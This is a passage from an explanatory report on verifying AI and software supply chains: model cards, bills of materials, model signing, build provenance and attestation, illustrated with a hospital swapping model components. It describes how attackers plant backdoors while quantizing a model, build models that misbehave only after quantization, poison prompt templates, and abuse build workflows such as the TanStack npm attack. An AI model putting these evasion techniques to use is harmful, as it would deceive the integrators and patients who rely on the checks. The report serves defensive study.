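Such proofs have been too laborious for most software, especially programs with complicated memory use or many outside libraries. That may be changing, as Anthropic lists formalising mathematical proofs among the tasks Claude can take on, since a computer can check the work reliably. A proof is realistic for the hospital's module because it is small, but tests and reviews were the practical choice for half a million lines of Bun.

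### Separate authors, same mistakes

If the old module were lost, the hospital could ask two agents to write replacements separately from the same instructions and compare their outputs. Engineers have long used a form of this idea called N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program independently, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and reports that people are experimenting with it again now that language models have made extra versions cheap to produce.

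The appeal comes from a simple multiplication. If versions A and B fail independently, then:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails)

If modules A and B each mishandle one message in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will mishandle the same message only about once in a million messages. But if half of B's failures fall on messages that A also mishandles, both will fail on one message in 2,000, which is 500 times as often.

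John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently, presenting their results in 1985 and publishing a longer paper in 1986. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes their experiment, in which 27 students at two universities each wrote a program from the same requirements and every version was run on a million tests. The programs were individually very reliable, but several of them failed on the same test far more often than independence would predict. Ganssle, an engineer who writes about embedded systems, notes that many failed in exactly the same way on the same input. Knight and Leveson concluded that for this problem the assumption "does not hold".

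Engineers had borrowed the idea of redundancy from hardware, where it works well. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991) explains that hardware parts fail independently when they physically wear out, but that software with design faults may not. Programmers can make the same mistakes because most of them find the same cases hard to reason about, and an ambiguous requirement can mislead them all in the same way.

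Some proponents of N-version programming criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their critics had made inaccurate statements about what they had done. The experiment used only student programs for a single problem, which is a narrow base, and its conclusion was limited to that problem. Les Hatton later argued from the available data that several versions are likely to be more reliable than one, even if they share errors. Other researchers replied that his argument relies on the assumption that the benefit of using several versions keeps growing as the individual programs improve, which may be false.

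Extra versions of a module can help, but nobody can calculate how much by multiplying their failure rates, which assumes that the versions fail independently. For systems that must almost never fail, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify this assumption. Confirming that two versions fail together less than once in a billion runs would take billions of runs.

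Copies of one language model probably share more errors than the 27 students did, because they have the same training. The agents that reviewed Bun's code were also copies of Claude. Sumner gave them the changes without the writing agent's reasoning, so they couldn't be misled by it, but they could still make the same mistakes.

At the hospital, the risk is highest if one agent writes both the module and its new tests. Told to "cut messages to 800 words", the agent will probably assume in both the module and the tests that this means the first 800, so every test will pass, including those with long messages. The new module would fail a test that compared its output with the old module's stored output for a single 850-word message from last year's mail.

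## What model cards and bills of materials record

The hospital now has a new model, a rebuilt test set and a rewritten text-preparation module. If a patient complains next year that the system ignored an urgent message, someone will have to work out which versions were running when the message arrived and which tests they had passed. Two kinds of document hold this information. A model card describes one model for human readers, and a bill of materials lists a system's parts in a form that programs can also read.

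### Model cards

In a model card, the maker of a model describes its intended use, training, test results and limits. According to *MetaGAI* (2026), Mitchell and colleagues introduced model cards in 2019, and Pushkarna and colleagues introduced data cards, the equivalent for datasets, in 2022. The maker usually writes the card around the time of release. For a publicly downloadable model, the card normally sits beside the model files on a site such as Hugging Face. The site keeps old versions of both, but nothing requires the maker to update the card when the files change.

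A card helps most when an integrator is comparing candidate replacements. If a candidate's card reports tests only in English, the hospital knows to test its Spanish messages first. But the card describes the copy that the maker tested on its own serving stack. Someone who publishes a quantized copy can reuse the original's card, including safety results that may no longer hold. Some of Kadadekar's quantized copies had lost most of their refusals.

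### SBOMs and AIBOMs

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. Producers normally create one with a tool that scans the source code or the finished program, and the two scans can give different lists. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, published in July 2026 by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with partners from 13 other countries, therefore calls for each SBOM to state the stage at which it was made. It also calls for each component's name, version, producer, licence and dependencies.

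The author of an SBOM does not have to be the software's producer, since a customer can scan a product it has bought. CISA wants a new SBOM for every release. Where information is missing, the author should state whether it is unknown or withheld. The 2026 version of the guidance requires a hash for each component and the author's signature, which the 2021 version did not.

CISA lets an SBOM leave out files that are not code, which could include a model's weights, and it leaves AI-specific fields to other guidance. An AIBOM fills this gap by also listing models, datasets and their configuration. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group recommends recording each model's version, producer, hash, training methods and the earlier model it came from. For datasets, it recommends recording a hash and how the data was collected, processed and labelled. These recommendations are voluntary.

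Under the G7 guidance, an author who has no access to the model file should enter its hash as "unknown". A hospital that uses its model over the internet would therefore enter "unknown" unless the supplier provides the hash.

### Model and dataset fields in the two main formats

Most software bills of materials use the CycloneDX or SPDX format. In CycloneDX, a model is a component of the type "machine-learning-model", with a name, a version and optional hashes. The component can contain a model card with three main parts. The first covers the model's task, architecture, datasets, inputs and outputs, the second gives test results, and the third covers intended users, limits and ethical concerns.

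CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* includes an example for a speech model that lists a word error rate of 3.2 percent on general English, with a confidence interval from 3.0 to 3.5. Datasets are separate components that the model's entry references, so several models that used the same dataset can point to one entry.

SPDX divides its fields into profiles. The *AI* profile covers models and AI systems, and the *Dataset* profile covers how a dataset was prepared, its characteristics and how to access it. Both require an entry for the licence that the author concludes applies. Many descriptive fields are optional, including the model's type and limitations, according to nd-crane's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*. The field for a file's hash is also optional in a draft of SPDX 3.0 from the standards body OMG.

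### The hospital's record before and after swap A

The shortened CycloneDX record below shows the hospital's message sorter before and after swap A. Lines marked with a minus sign appear only in the earlier version, lines marked with a plus sign appear only in the later one, and unmarked lines appear in both. The hashes are invented and cut short.

```
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
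- "serialNumber": "urn:uuid:3f0a...",
+ "serialNumber": "urn:uuid:c81d...",
- "metadata": { "timestamp": "2026-01-12T09:00:00Z" },
+ "metadata": { "timestamp": "2026-04-07T09:00:00Z" },
  "components": [
    { "type": "machine-learning-model",
-     "supplier": { "name": "Old Supplier" },
+     "supplier": { "name": "New Supplier" },
-     "name": "old-model", "version": "3.2",
+     "name": "new-model", "version": "1.0",
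-     "hashes": [ { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9c41..." } ],
+     "hashes": [ { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "e07a..." } ],
      "modelCard": {
        "modelParameters": {
          "task": "rate urgency of patient messages",
          "datasets": [ { "ref": "test-messages" } ] },
        "quantitativeAnalysis": { "performanceMetrics": [
          { "type": "urgent messages caught", "value": "98%" } ] } },
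      "externalReferences": [
-       { "type": "quality-metrics", "url": "reports/january" } ] },
+       { "type": "quality-metrics", "url": "reports/april" } ] },
    { "type": "file", "name": "prompt.txt",
-     "hashes": [ { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "5b77..." } ] },
+     "hashes": [ { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "d2f6..." } ] },
    { "type": "data", "bom-ref": "test-messages",
      "name": "urgency-test-messages",
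      "hashes": [ { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "71ae..." } ] },
    { "type": "library", "name": "text-preparation", "version": "2.4",
      "hashes": [ { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "08bc..." } ] }
  ]
```

CycloneDX recommends a new serial number for every record, even when the contents are the same, so the new number does not by itself show that a component changed. The prompt's hash changes because engineers rewrote the prompt for the new model. If they had forgotten to update the hash, the record would wrongly pair the new model with the old prompt.

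The test result is 98 percent in both versions because the two models happen to catch the same share of urgent messages. A reader could not tell from that figure alone whether the hospital had tested the new model or copied the old result, but the link to a dated report shows which it did.

The last two entries stay the same because swap A changes only the model and its prompt. Swap B would change the hash of the test messages, and swap C would change the version and hash of the text-preparation module. A full record would also list the serving stack and every library the system uses.

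### Binding a record to a file

A record that identifies a model only by its title is like the part number on GM's ignition switch. Anyone can check that the name on the delivered file matches the name in the record:

name(delivered file) = name in the record

But a supplier can retrain, quantize or fine-tune the model and keep its name, and the check will still pass. Adding a version number helps only if the supplier changes it whenever the file changes.

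A hash depends on the file's contents, so the stronger check is:

H(delivered file) = hash in the record

If the supplier delivers a 4-bit copy of a 16-bit model, the left side changes and the check fails, whatever the supplier calls the copy. A mismatch shows only that the files differ, not how they differ or whether the difference matters for the hospital's patients.

Hashing one file is rarely enough, because a large model often has several weight files plus separate files for the tokenizer and configuration. A record that covers only the weights would not reveal a change to the tokenizer or the inference engine, so each would need its own entry.

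Someone also has to compute the hash from the copy that is running. In swap D, the record contains the hash of the full-precision model that the hospital tested. The host runs a lower-precision copy with a different hash, but the hospital cannot compute that hash because the copy is on the host's machine, so it cannot detect the swap from the record.

### How complete published records are

Of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026, 498 had a model card, although the quality of the cards varied greatly (*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026)). *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found cards for only 67 percent of about two million models on the site. The median card had 238 words.

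Model cards cover some topics much better than others. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) scored 100 Hugging Face cards and found that over 90 percent covered the model's architecture, test metrics and computing needs, but over 80 percent had nothing on interpretability (how to understand the model's decisions). Liang and colleagues found in 2024 that sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete.

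*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) is the largest measurement of AIBOMs. The study covered 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. An open-source generator built an AIBOM for each model from the information on its page and scored the AIBOM's completeness out of 100. The average score was 54.3 and the highest was 68.7.

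| Field | Share of the 97,940 records that contain it |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |
| Intended use | 0% |

Even the average of 54 overstates how much the records document about the models. Every record earned the full 20 points for required fields such as the format's name and a serial number, which contain no information about the model. Nearly all records also had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

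The zero for intended use is probably due at least in part to the generator, because *AI Transparency Atlas* found that intended use was one of 11 recurring topics in model cards. Erfan and colleagues' scores therefore reflect the generator as well as the model makers. The bigger gap for detecting replaced models is that the fields they counted do not include a file hash, so the scores cannot show how many records would reveal a changed file.

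The 269 top-scoring records also included many quantized copies. A copy can have one of the most complete records on the site and still behave differently from the original.

Ordinary SBOMs are older, but they have large gaps too. Zięba-Kozarzewski (2026), in *No Edges, No Verdict*, examined 77,092 readable SBOMs from public code repositories and found that 52.9 percent omitted the field that shows which components depend on which. Nearly half of the files carried a marker from a single automated project that had run SBOM tools over public code in 2022. Without that project's files, 42.3 percent omitted the field.

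This field shows which other parts of the system use the one being replaced. Without it, the hospital might update a library and not know that its text-preparation module relies on that library. Missing links can also mislead security tools. In a small test on 18 SBOMs, a tool that treated components with no recorded link as unused dismissed 5 of 14 vulnerabilities that attackers were known to exploit. One was Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library. CycloneDX lets authors declare whether a list is complete, but only 59 of 61,691 CycloneDX files included this declaration.

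Existing entries can be wrong. Every tool tested in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) was less than 20 percent accurate on the supplier and licence fields. *Beyond Compliance* (2026), which studied the SBOMs that GitHub generates automatically, found that missing or inexact version numbers make security tools either raise too many alarms or ignore affected components. Inexact versions can also hide a replacement. If the hospital's record gives a library's version as "2.4 or later", the entry is still true after the library changes to 2.5, so it does not show the change.

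### Two proposals for verifiable records

*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) proposes a record in which every important part of an AI system has a signed hash. Separate entries describe the training data, training code, weights, configuration and inference code, and each entry links to those it depends on. An auditor can therefore trace the deployed system back to the datasets behind it. If someone alters the weights, the hash of the altered weights no longer matches the signed one, and the trace breaks there.

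Safronov and colleagues compared TAIBOM with model cards, SPDX and CycloneDX on four tasks: declaring training data, detecting poisoned data, detecting a tampered system and tracing known software vulnerabilities. They concluded from the designs, without running an experiment, that TAIBOM does better on all four. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older formats. They rate CycloneDX as having no tamper detection for datasets, although they acknowledge elsewhere that it supports dataset hashes. SPDX also has a Build profile with fields for a build's settings and the hash of its configuration file. TAIBOM's real advantage is that signed links are part of its basic design, while hashes are optional in the older formats.

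Safronov and colleagues acknowledge that a signed record is only as trustworthy as the people who supply the data and hold the signing keys, and that TAIBOM does not yet have a procedure for withdrawing trust from a part later found to be compromised. Hashing and signing petabytes of data also takes a lot of computation, so they suggest signing a sample.

The chance of detecting replaced images depends heavily on the size of that sample. Carlini and colleagues needed to replace only 1,000 of about 400 million images to corrupt a model. If the signature covers a random 1 percent of the images and the attacker doesn't know which, the chance that it misses all 1,000 is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004 percent. If it covers 0.01 percent, which is still 40,000 images, the chance rises to 0.9999^1000, or about 90 percent.

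Radanliev and colleagues extended CycloneDX and built working software. Their record includes hashes of the model file, the container (the packaged software environment the model runs in) and the output. It also includes the conditions under which the model ran, such as its numerical precision, so an honest host using their format would have to disclose the quantization in swap D.

They tested four things:

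- On 25 sample records, the software caught every formatting error, including missing hashes.
- Using the records, they rebuilt software environments at four separate sites, and the results matched the originals 98.7 percent of the time.
- Across 17 data-analysis workflows, 96.2 percent of the software's vulnerability matches were correct, and it found 91.4 percent of the vulnerabilities it should have found.
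- The time an analyst spent checking each record fell from 110 minutes to 41.

These results are encouraging for record-keeping, but the team did not test whether the records would reveal a replaced model. The paper's sample record also labels its model "ai-model" instead of CycloneDX's "machine-learning-model", so a program that strictly enforces the standard could reject the record.

### What the law requires, and from when

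The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements, from routers to office software, to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. The Act came into force in December 2024, but this requirement applies from 11 December 2027. The SBOM must cover at least the product's top-level dependencies, but the manufacturer doesn't have to publish it, so a customer may never see it. The Act excludes medical devices covered by the EU's medical device regulation.

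Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has required makers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation and to give companies that build on their models a shorter set of information, including the model's architecture, licence and release date. The Act does not require the shorter set to include a hash. Makers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the requirement took effect.

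Makers of high-risk AI systems must keep a fuller file that explains how they used other companies' pre-trained models and includes dated and signed test reports. This duty was originally due to apply to most such systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

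A US executive order of May 2021 made SBOMs an expectation for software sold to the federal government. No general rule requires every vendor to provide one, but individual agencies can require it in their contracts. CISA's 2026 guidance adds no requirements. Some programmes go further, and Greenberg Traurig's *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* (2025) advises companies interested in Golden Dome, the planned US missile defence system, to prepare bills of materials that go down to individual components.

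The firmest US rule on SBOMs applies to medical devices. Since 29 March 2023, companies that apply to the Food and Drug Administration to market a device that runs software and can connect to the internet have had to supply an SBOM. It must cover the device's commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software. The law does not mention model weights or training data.

*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 8 October 2026) describes a bill proposed by Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand. The bill, which is not law, would require companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more to report on their security practices and on who has access to their model weights. They would have to certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate, and report national security incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72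 hours.

### Records that suppliers write about themselves

The main objection to all these documents is that companies usually write them about their own products. Safronov and colleagues make this point about model cards, which nobody has to check against the training data or the finished model. A signature does not solve the problem because, as CISA explains, an SBOM's accuracy and completeness need separate checks.

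Defenders of such records can reply that a false entry leaves evidence and exposes its author to punishment. Some laws support this argument. Under the EU AI Act, a company that gives authorities incorrect or misleading information in answer to a request can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1 percent of its worldwide turnover. For larger companies, the limit is the higher of the two. The Senate bill's regular certifications would similarly give investigators a dated statement in the company's name to check later.

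The threat of punishment works only if an entry is specific enough to be false. "Model: new-model, version 1.0" is arguably true of both the full-precision model and the copy that the host quantized in swap D, and a placeholder description cannot be false. A supplier that enters a hash or a stated precision risks punishment if it then delivers something else. Punishment also tends to come late. Prosecutors used GM's own documents, which recorded the change to its ignition switch, but by then people had died.

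Liability also does little about honest mistakes. The missing links and wrong licences in published SBOMs mostly come from poor tools, and the people who ran them may not know about the errors.

The hospital can narrow these gaps by requiring in its contract that the host provide a record of the hash and numerical precision of the model being served, and a new record before any change. Under CISA's rule on missing information, a host that preferred not to give the precision would have to state that it was withholding it. If the host then switched to a lower-precision copy without a new record, it would be in breach of contract, but the hospital would still need some way to detect the switch.

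## Signatures and records of how a component was built

The contract requires the hospital's host to record the hash of the model it serves. But anyone who can replace a model file can usually replace the hash written beside it. If the supplier signs the hash, a forger also needs the supplier's secret key. A build attestation adds a signed statement of how the file was built, from what inputs and by which system.

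### Signing a model step by step

A large model arrives as a folder of files. Signing them one by one leaves a gap that Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes: people can combine correctly signed files that don't belong together, such as new weights and an old tokenizer. The OpenSSF Model Signing format (OMS) covers the whole folder with one signature. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, formalised it in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, set out the format, which would work like this for the hospital's new model:

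1. The supplier's signing program computes a hash of every file.
2. The program lists the files and their hashes in a manifest, shown here with invented hashes:

```
weights-1.safetensors    e07a...
weights-2.safetensors    41cd...
tokenizer.json           9b30...
config.json              c5e8...
```

3. The program signs the manifest.
4. The supplier publishes the signature as a separate file, so the model's own files stay as they were.
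5. Before loading the model, the hospital verifies it.

Verification succeeds only if both of these hold:

Verify(public key, manifest, signature) = true

H(file i) = hash i in the manifest, for every file i

In Red Hat's demonstration, an engineer signs IBM's Granite 3.2 2B model, deletes its configuration file and repeats the signature check. The check fails, although the weights haven't changed.

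*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends verifying a model right after download and again just before loading it into memory, to detect changes made to the files in between.

The usual signature check shows only that a particular supplier signed the files. If the supplier retrains the model and signs the result under the old name, both versions pass. To notice the replacement, an integrator such as a hospital needs to keep the manifest of the version it tested and compare every later delivery with it.

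Files outside the manifest have no protection. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates that wrap a user's text before the model reads it, and reports that it got past signatures covering only part of a release, such as the weights. Signing the templates and metadata as well, and checking them when the model runs, would have stopped the attack.

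### Short-lived certificates and a public log

Someone who steals a company's long-lived signing key can sign anything in the company's name. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids such keys. The signer, a person or an automated build system, proves its identity through an existing account, such as one with GitHub or Google. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties a new key to that account. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model.

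Sigstore also records the signature and certificate in a public log whose entries cannot be deleted. With proof of that entry, anyone can still verify the model after the certificate has expired. A company that monitors the log can also find signatures made in its name without authorisation, perhaps by a rogue employee.

To verify a model, the user has to supply the identity they expect, such as an email address, and the login provider that vouches for it. This is easy to get wrong, because an impostor can register a name resembling a famous laboratory's and obtain a valid certificate for it. Only a user who knows the laboratory's real identity will notice.

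### What a build attestation adds

A build attestation records how the supplier made the files, which the signed manifest does not. It is usually stored as an in-toto statement, a standard format that lists one or more files by hash and attaches a claim about them. OMS stores its manifest in this format too.

The claims that matter most here follow SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for judging how far to trust a build. A SLSA provenance record covers the build system's identity, the instructions and parameters, the environment variables and the hashes of the dependencies, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). For the hospital's rewritten text-preparation module, a simplified version might read:

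```
file:          text-preparation 3.0, hash 7d12...
builder:       hospital build server
source:        text-preparation repository, commit 4be9...
parameters:    release build
dependencies:  tokenizer library, hash 60fa...
```

If someone swaps the tokenizer library and rebuilds the module, an accurate record for the new build will contain a different hash for that library. With only a signature, staff would learn that the module had changed but would have to work out why.

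SLSA also grades the build system. At Build Level 2, the build runs on a hosted service that signs the record. Build Level 3 adds isolation, so that one build cannot influence another or access the signing credentials.

CoSAI would also let signers attest to a model's properties, such as its score on a named test. Whoever ran the hospital's trial could sign a statement that the model with a given hash caught 98 percent of urgent messages. Unlike a model card on a website, the signed statement would tie that result to one file.

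### When someone quantizes a signed model

Many people who run models locally use a copy quantized by a third party. The copy's hashes don't match the original manifest, so verification fails whether the copy was made carefully or sabotaged.

The person who makes a derivative model can sign it, and CoSAI calls for a new signature on every fine-tuned, distilled or quantized derivative. At the second of CoSAI's three maturity levels, these signatures form a chain from each derivative back to its parent. But a new signature proves only who published the derivative. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that someone who plants a backdoor while quantizing a model can also validly sign the result.

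Confirming the link to the parent means repeating the conversion and comparing hashes. In slightly simplified notation, the claim to check is:

Q = T(W, recipe, calibration data; environment)

Here W is the full-precision model, T is the quantization program and Q is the quantized copy. The recipe sets the precision of each block of weights. The calibration data are statistics that guide the rounding, and the environment includes the processor and the settings used to compile the program.

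Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of GGUF models on Hugging Face in August 2026. None recorded the build environment, and the GGUF format has no field for it. Only 19 model cards stated which release of the quantization program was used. The weights and calibration data were available for up to 148 of the repositories, so missing source material was a smaller problem than missing build information.

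They then tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories whose publisher had disclosed an unusual amount of detail. Using only the details on the model cards, they reproduced one file exactly. On an ordinary PC processor, they reproduced seven after adding the missing details. The main omission was the recipe, which kept some blocks at higher precision than the standard 4-bit format named on the cards. The eighth file came from an older release, and none of the six builds they tried reproduced it.

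The environment matters because some processors fuse a multiplication and an addition into one step and round once instead of twice. An Apple machine and a Linux PC started from identical weights but produced different files in three of four formats. Switching off the fusing made all four match, with no measurable loss of quality in the one model checked. A proposal to make this change in llama.cpp, the program that produced the files, was still open in September 2026.

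If honest builds of the same model can differ, an attacker can hide changes within those differences. In a model with 1.1 billion weights at 4 bits, an attacker could have shifted about 2 million weights by one step each without exceeding the differences between honest builds. Most such changes would have little effect, but a targeted edit can have more. By slightly altering the numbers for a single word, Liu and Tsai made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical tests detected the change. Comparing hashes would have caught it, provided that honest rebuilds always give the same result.

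Calibration data need their own hash. Recalculating one model's statistics from the same text gave values that differed from the published ones by about 0.005 percent, and using the new values changed 141 of the copy's 335 blocks of weights.

Current tools only partly record how a component was built. The OMS format reserves space for extra information about a model, but support for using that space was still to come in June 2025. SLSA's general fields could hold the calibration data and build settings, though no rule requires them. The program ggufpacker packages a copy's inputs and publishes proof that separate machines rebuilt the copy identically, but only for files its users pack with it.

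Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes a record designed for the purpose. The document is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It is an early proposal, not a standard, and the March 2026 version expired on 2 October. Sharif, who works at the company CyberSecAI, wants a chain of signed records that runs from the training data through the weights and any quantized copy to the deployed model and its answers. The quantization record contains:

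- the hashes of the parent and the copy
- the method, and the name and hash of the program that applied it
- the largest and the average squared rounding error in each layer

This would let the hospital reject a copy that has no link to the model it tested, or one with suspiciously large errors. It would not have exposed the altered word, because edits that small can stay within any reasonable error limit. Liu and Tsai also note that the draft does not require a hash of the calibration data, and that the program's hash identifies the program but does not describe how to build an equivalent one on another machine. The proposal is a good way to record who vouches for a copy, but a weaker test of whether the copy is faithful.

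### Who signs and who checks in 2026

NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, signed models carry a badge, and customers can download the signature and NVIDIA's public certificate and check the signature with open-source software.

Google has tried automatic signing on its model-sharing site, Kaggle. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which the site signed each model at upload with the uploader's identity and displayed the result. Uploaders do not have to sign models themselves, but the signature does not reveal changes made before upload. CoSAI recommends also signing the model at the end of training, because an insider could alter it before publication.

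When OpenSSF released its signing software, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) reported that sites such as Kaggle and Hugging Face did not show that an uploaded model matched what its makers had trained. In August 2026, *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* still described signing a complete release as rare on open model sites.

*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that producers sign models, but that enforcing signature checks when a server downloads a model is still manual. Red Hat ships a tool that runs the check automatically before a model starts, but only for deployments that an operator has labelled for checking. Without such a tool, a host can serve a signed model without anyone verifying its signature.

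Adoption is higher for ordinary software. Sigstore recorded 46 million signatures in the 13 months after its public release in 2021, according to *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025). Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, found that 43 percent of sampled packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry, and 40 percent on PyPI, its Python counterpart, had build provenance for at least one release. The sample favoured packages with frequent releases, so the share among all packages is probably lower. On RubyGems, the Ruby registry, only 5.9 percent of releases had Sigstore-style signatures.

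### When the signer's own build system is compromised

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 npm packages from TanStack, a family of libraries for building websites. Every malicious version carried valid build provenance. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attackers published them within six minutes. The malware stole login credentials and spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

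The attackers did not steal a password or forge a signature. SLSA (2026), the framework's own account of the attack, traces their steps:

- TanStack used GitHub's automated build service. One of its workflows ran code from outsiders' proposed changes with the project's own privileges, so the attackers proposed a change.
- Their code planted malicious files in a cache, a store of reusable files that the release workflow also used.
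- When the release workflow next ran, the planted code read its identity token from memory and used it to publish the packages.

The provenance correctly named TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch, because the build had happened there. It did not show that an outsider's code was running inside the build, so a customer who required exactly those values would have accepted the malware.

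Both workflow runs that published the malware were recorded as failed because TanStack's own tests had caught a problem, but the packages were already out. Standard verification tools don't check whether a run succeeded. SLSA estimates that an alert for packages published from failed runs could have shortened the exposure by hours.

Several reports described the packages as meeting SLSA Build Level 3, which would count heavily against the framework. The SLSA project disputes this, because npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, and Level 3 forbids both the shared cache and the exposed token. The project has an interest in defending its framework, but its argument holds for this route of attack. It also concedes that no level covers the careless workflow setting that let the attackers in, and that provenance does not show whether the source code is what its owners intended.

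Rebuilding a component independently offers better protection. Compiling TanStack's source on a separate machine, without the poisoned cache, would have produced a different file from the published one. The same comparison works for quantized models, which is why the missing build details matter.

In July, *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (Ose and Steindler, 2026) described changes that GitHub had made in response to such attacks, but the attacks continued. *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (Socket, 2026) reported ten malicious versions of another package in August, all with valid provenance. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported another case in September.

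According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), attackers inserted a backdoor into the build process of the software company SolarWinds. The source code stayed clean, the company signed the infected update with its own certificate, and about 18,000 customers installed it. CoSAI instead cites SolarWinds as an example of a leaked signing key. If the first account is right, the attackers needed no key, so short-lived certificates would not have stopped them.

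Model signing has the same problem. Google promotes it as a guarantee for every user of a model, but states that this assumes nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

### When someone takes over a trusted name

On 31 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of axios, a widely used JavaScript library, from its lead maintainer's npm account. The same month, an exposed access token led to malicious releases of LiteLLM, a Python package that connects applications to language models, as PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes. Both sets of releases carried the package's real name and came from an account or token with permission to publish.

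Build provenance can help detect a release uploaded with stolen credentials, because such a release skips the project's usual build system and may lack its usual record. The installation tool pnpm has an optional setting that refuses any version with weaker evidence than an earlier one. Santos-Grueiro found that only 17.5 percent of the npm packages that attackers had compromised since 2023 had any earlier evidence to compare with. Santos-Grueiro also reconstructed known attacks and judged that, for 15 of the 17 releases pnpm flagged, the attackers could have passed the check by adding evidence themselves.

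The setting also blocks legitimate releases. It stopped 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages from installing, 14 of them because of one security fix that a maintainer had published by hand. Even without signature checks, waiting a day before installing any new release would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases in the reconstruction, but an integrator forced to replace a component may feel unable to wait.

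### When the signer honestly signs the wrong model

A signature is not evidence of quality, so it stays valid even when the supplier makes a mistake. If the hospital's supplier uploaded last year's weights under this year's version number, every file's hash would still match the manifest.

An attacker can also prepare a full-precision model that behaves well until someone quantizes it. Whoever quantizes it does nothing wrong, and an independent rebuild reproduces the bad quantized copy exactly, so only tests of that copy would expose the problem. Sharif cites research in which such attacks succeeded 88.7 percent of the time. Liu and Tsai ran the published code of one such attack on a very small model and could not get it to work, so the success rate may depend heavily on the model.

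### What signatures show about the four swaps

In swap A, the hospital changes suppliers, so the signer's identity and all the hashes change, as staff already know. The signature is more useful after the swap, when staff can check that any copy they receive matches the one they tested. Checking the signature does not detect the 14 urgent messages that the new model misses and the old one caught.

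OMS can also cover datasets, so in swap B the hospital can sign its rebuilt test messages. If the old supplier had signed the lost set and the hospital had kept the manifest, a comparison would show that the two sets differ, but not that the new one has half as many hard messages.

Swap C passes every check. The hospital's build server compiles the rewritten module from the hospital's own repository, signs it and issues an accurate attestation that lists the commit, the builder and each dependency. An independent rebuild would also match. The module still discards the end of any message longer than 800 words, because the fault is in the source code and the build reproduces it faithfully. Once somebody has found the fault, staff can use the attestation to identify the commit and every system that runs the module.

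In swap D, the hospital cannot run the check on the host's files. The host can display the supplier's genuine signature for the full-precision model while using the lower-precision copy to rate patients' messages. Evidence of what the host runs has to come from its hardware or from the model's answers.

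## Proving which model is running

A signed manifest describes files, but a program on the host's server produces the patient's rating. The host's staff choose which file that program loads, at what precision, and with what hidden instructions.

Even an honest host may be serving a model that behaves in ways it never intended. In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium and the chip maker NVIDIA demonstrated how an attack on the servers running a model could affect its reasoning without ordinary security tools detecting it (Eclypsium, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, 2026). The same day, Lyngaas (2026) reported in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* that hackers who compromise AI hardware can make chatbots give faulty and dangerous answers.

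Two techniques can provide evidence about the running model. In hardware attestation, the processor signs a statement about the software loaded on it. In a cryptographic proof of inference, the provider sends an answer with a proof that particular weights produced it.

### What the processor measures and signs

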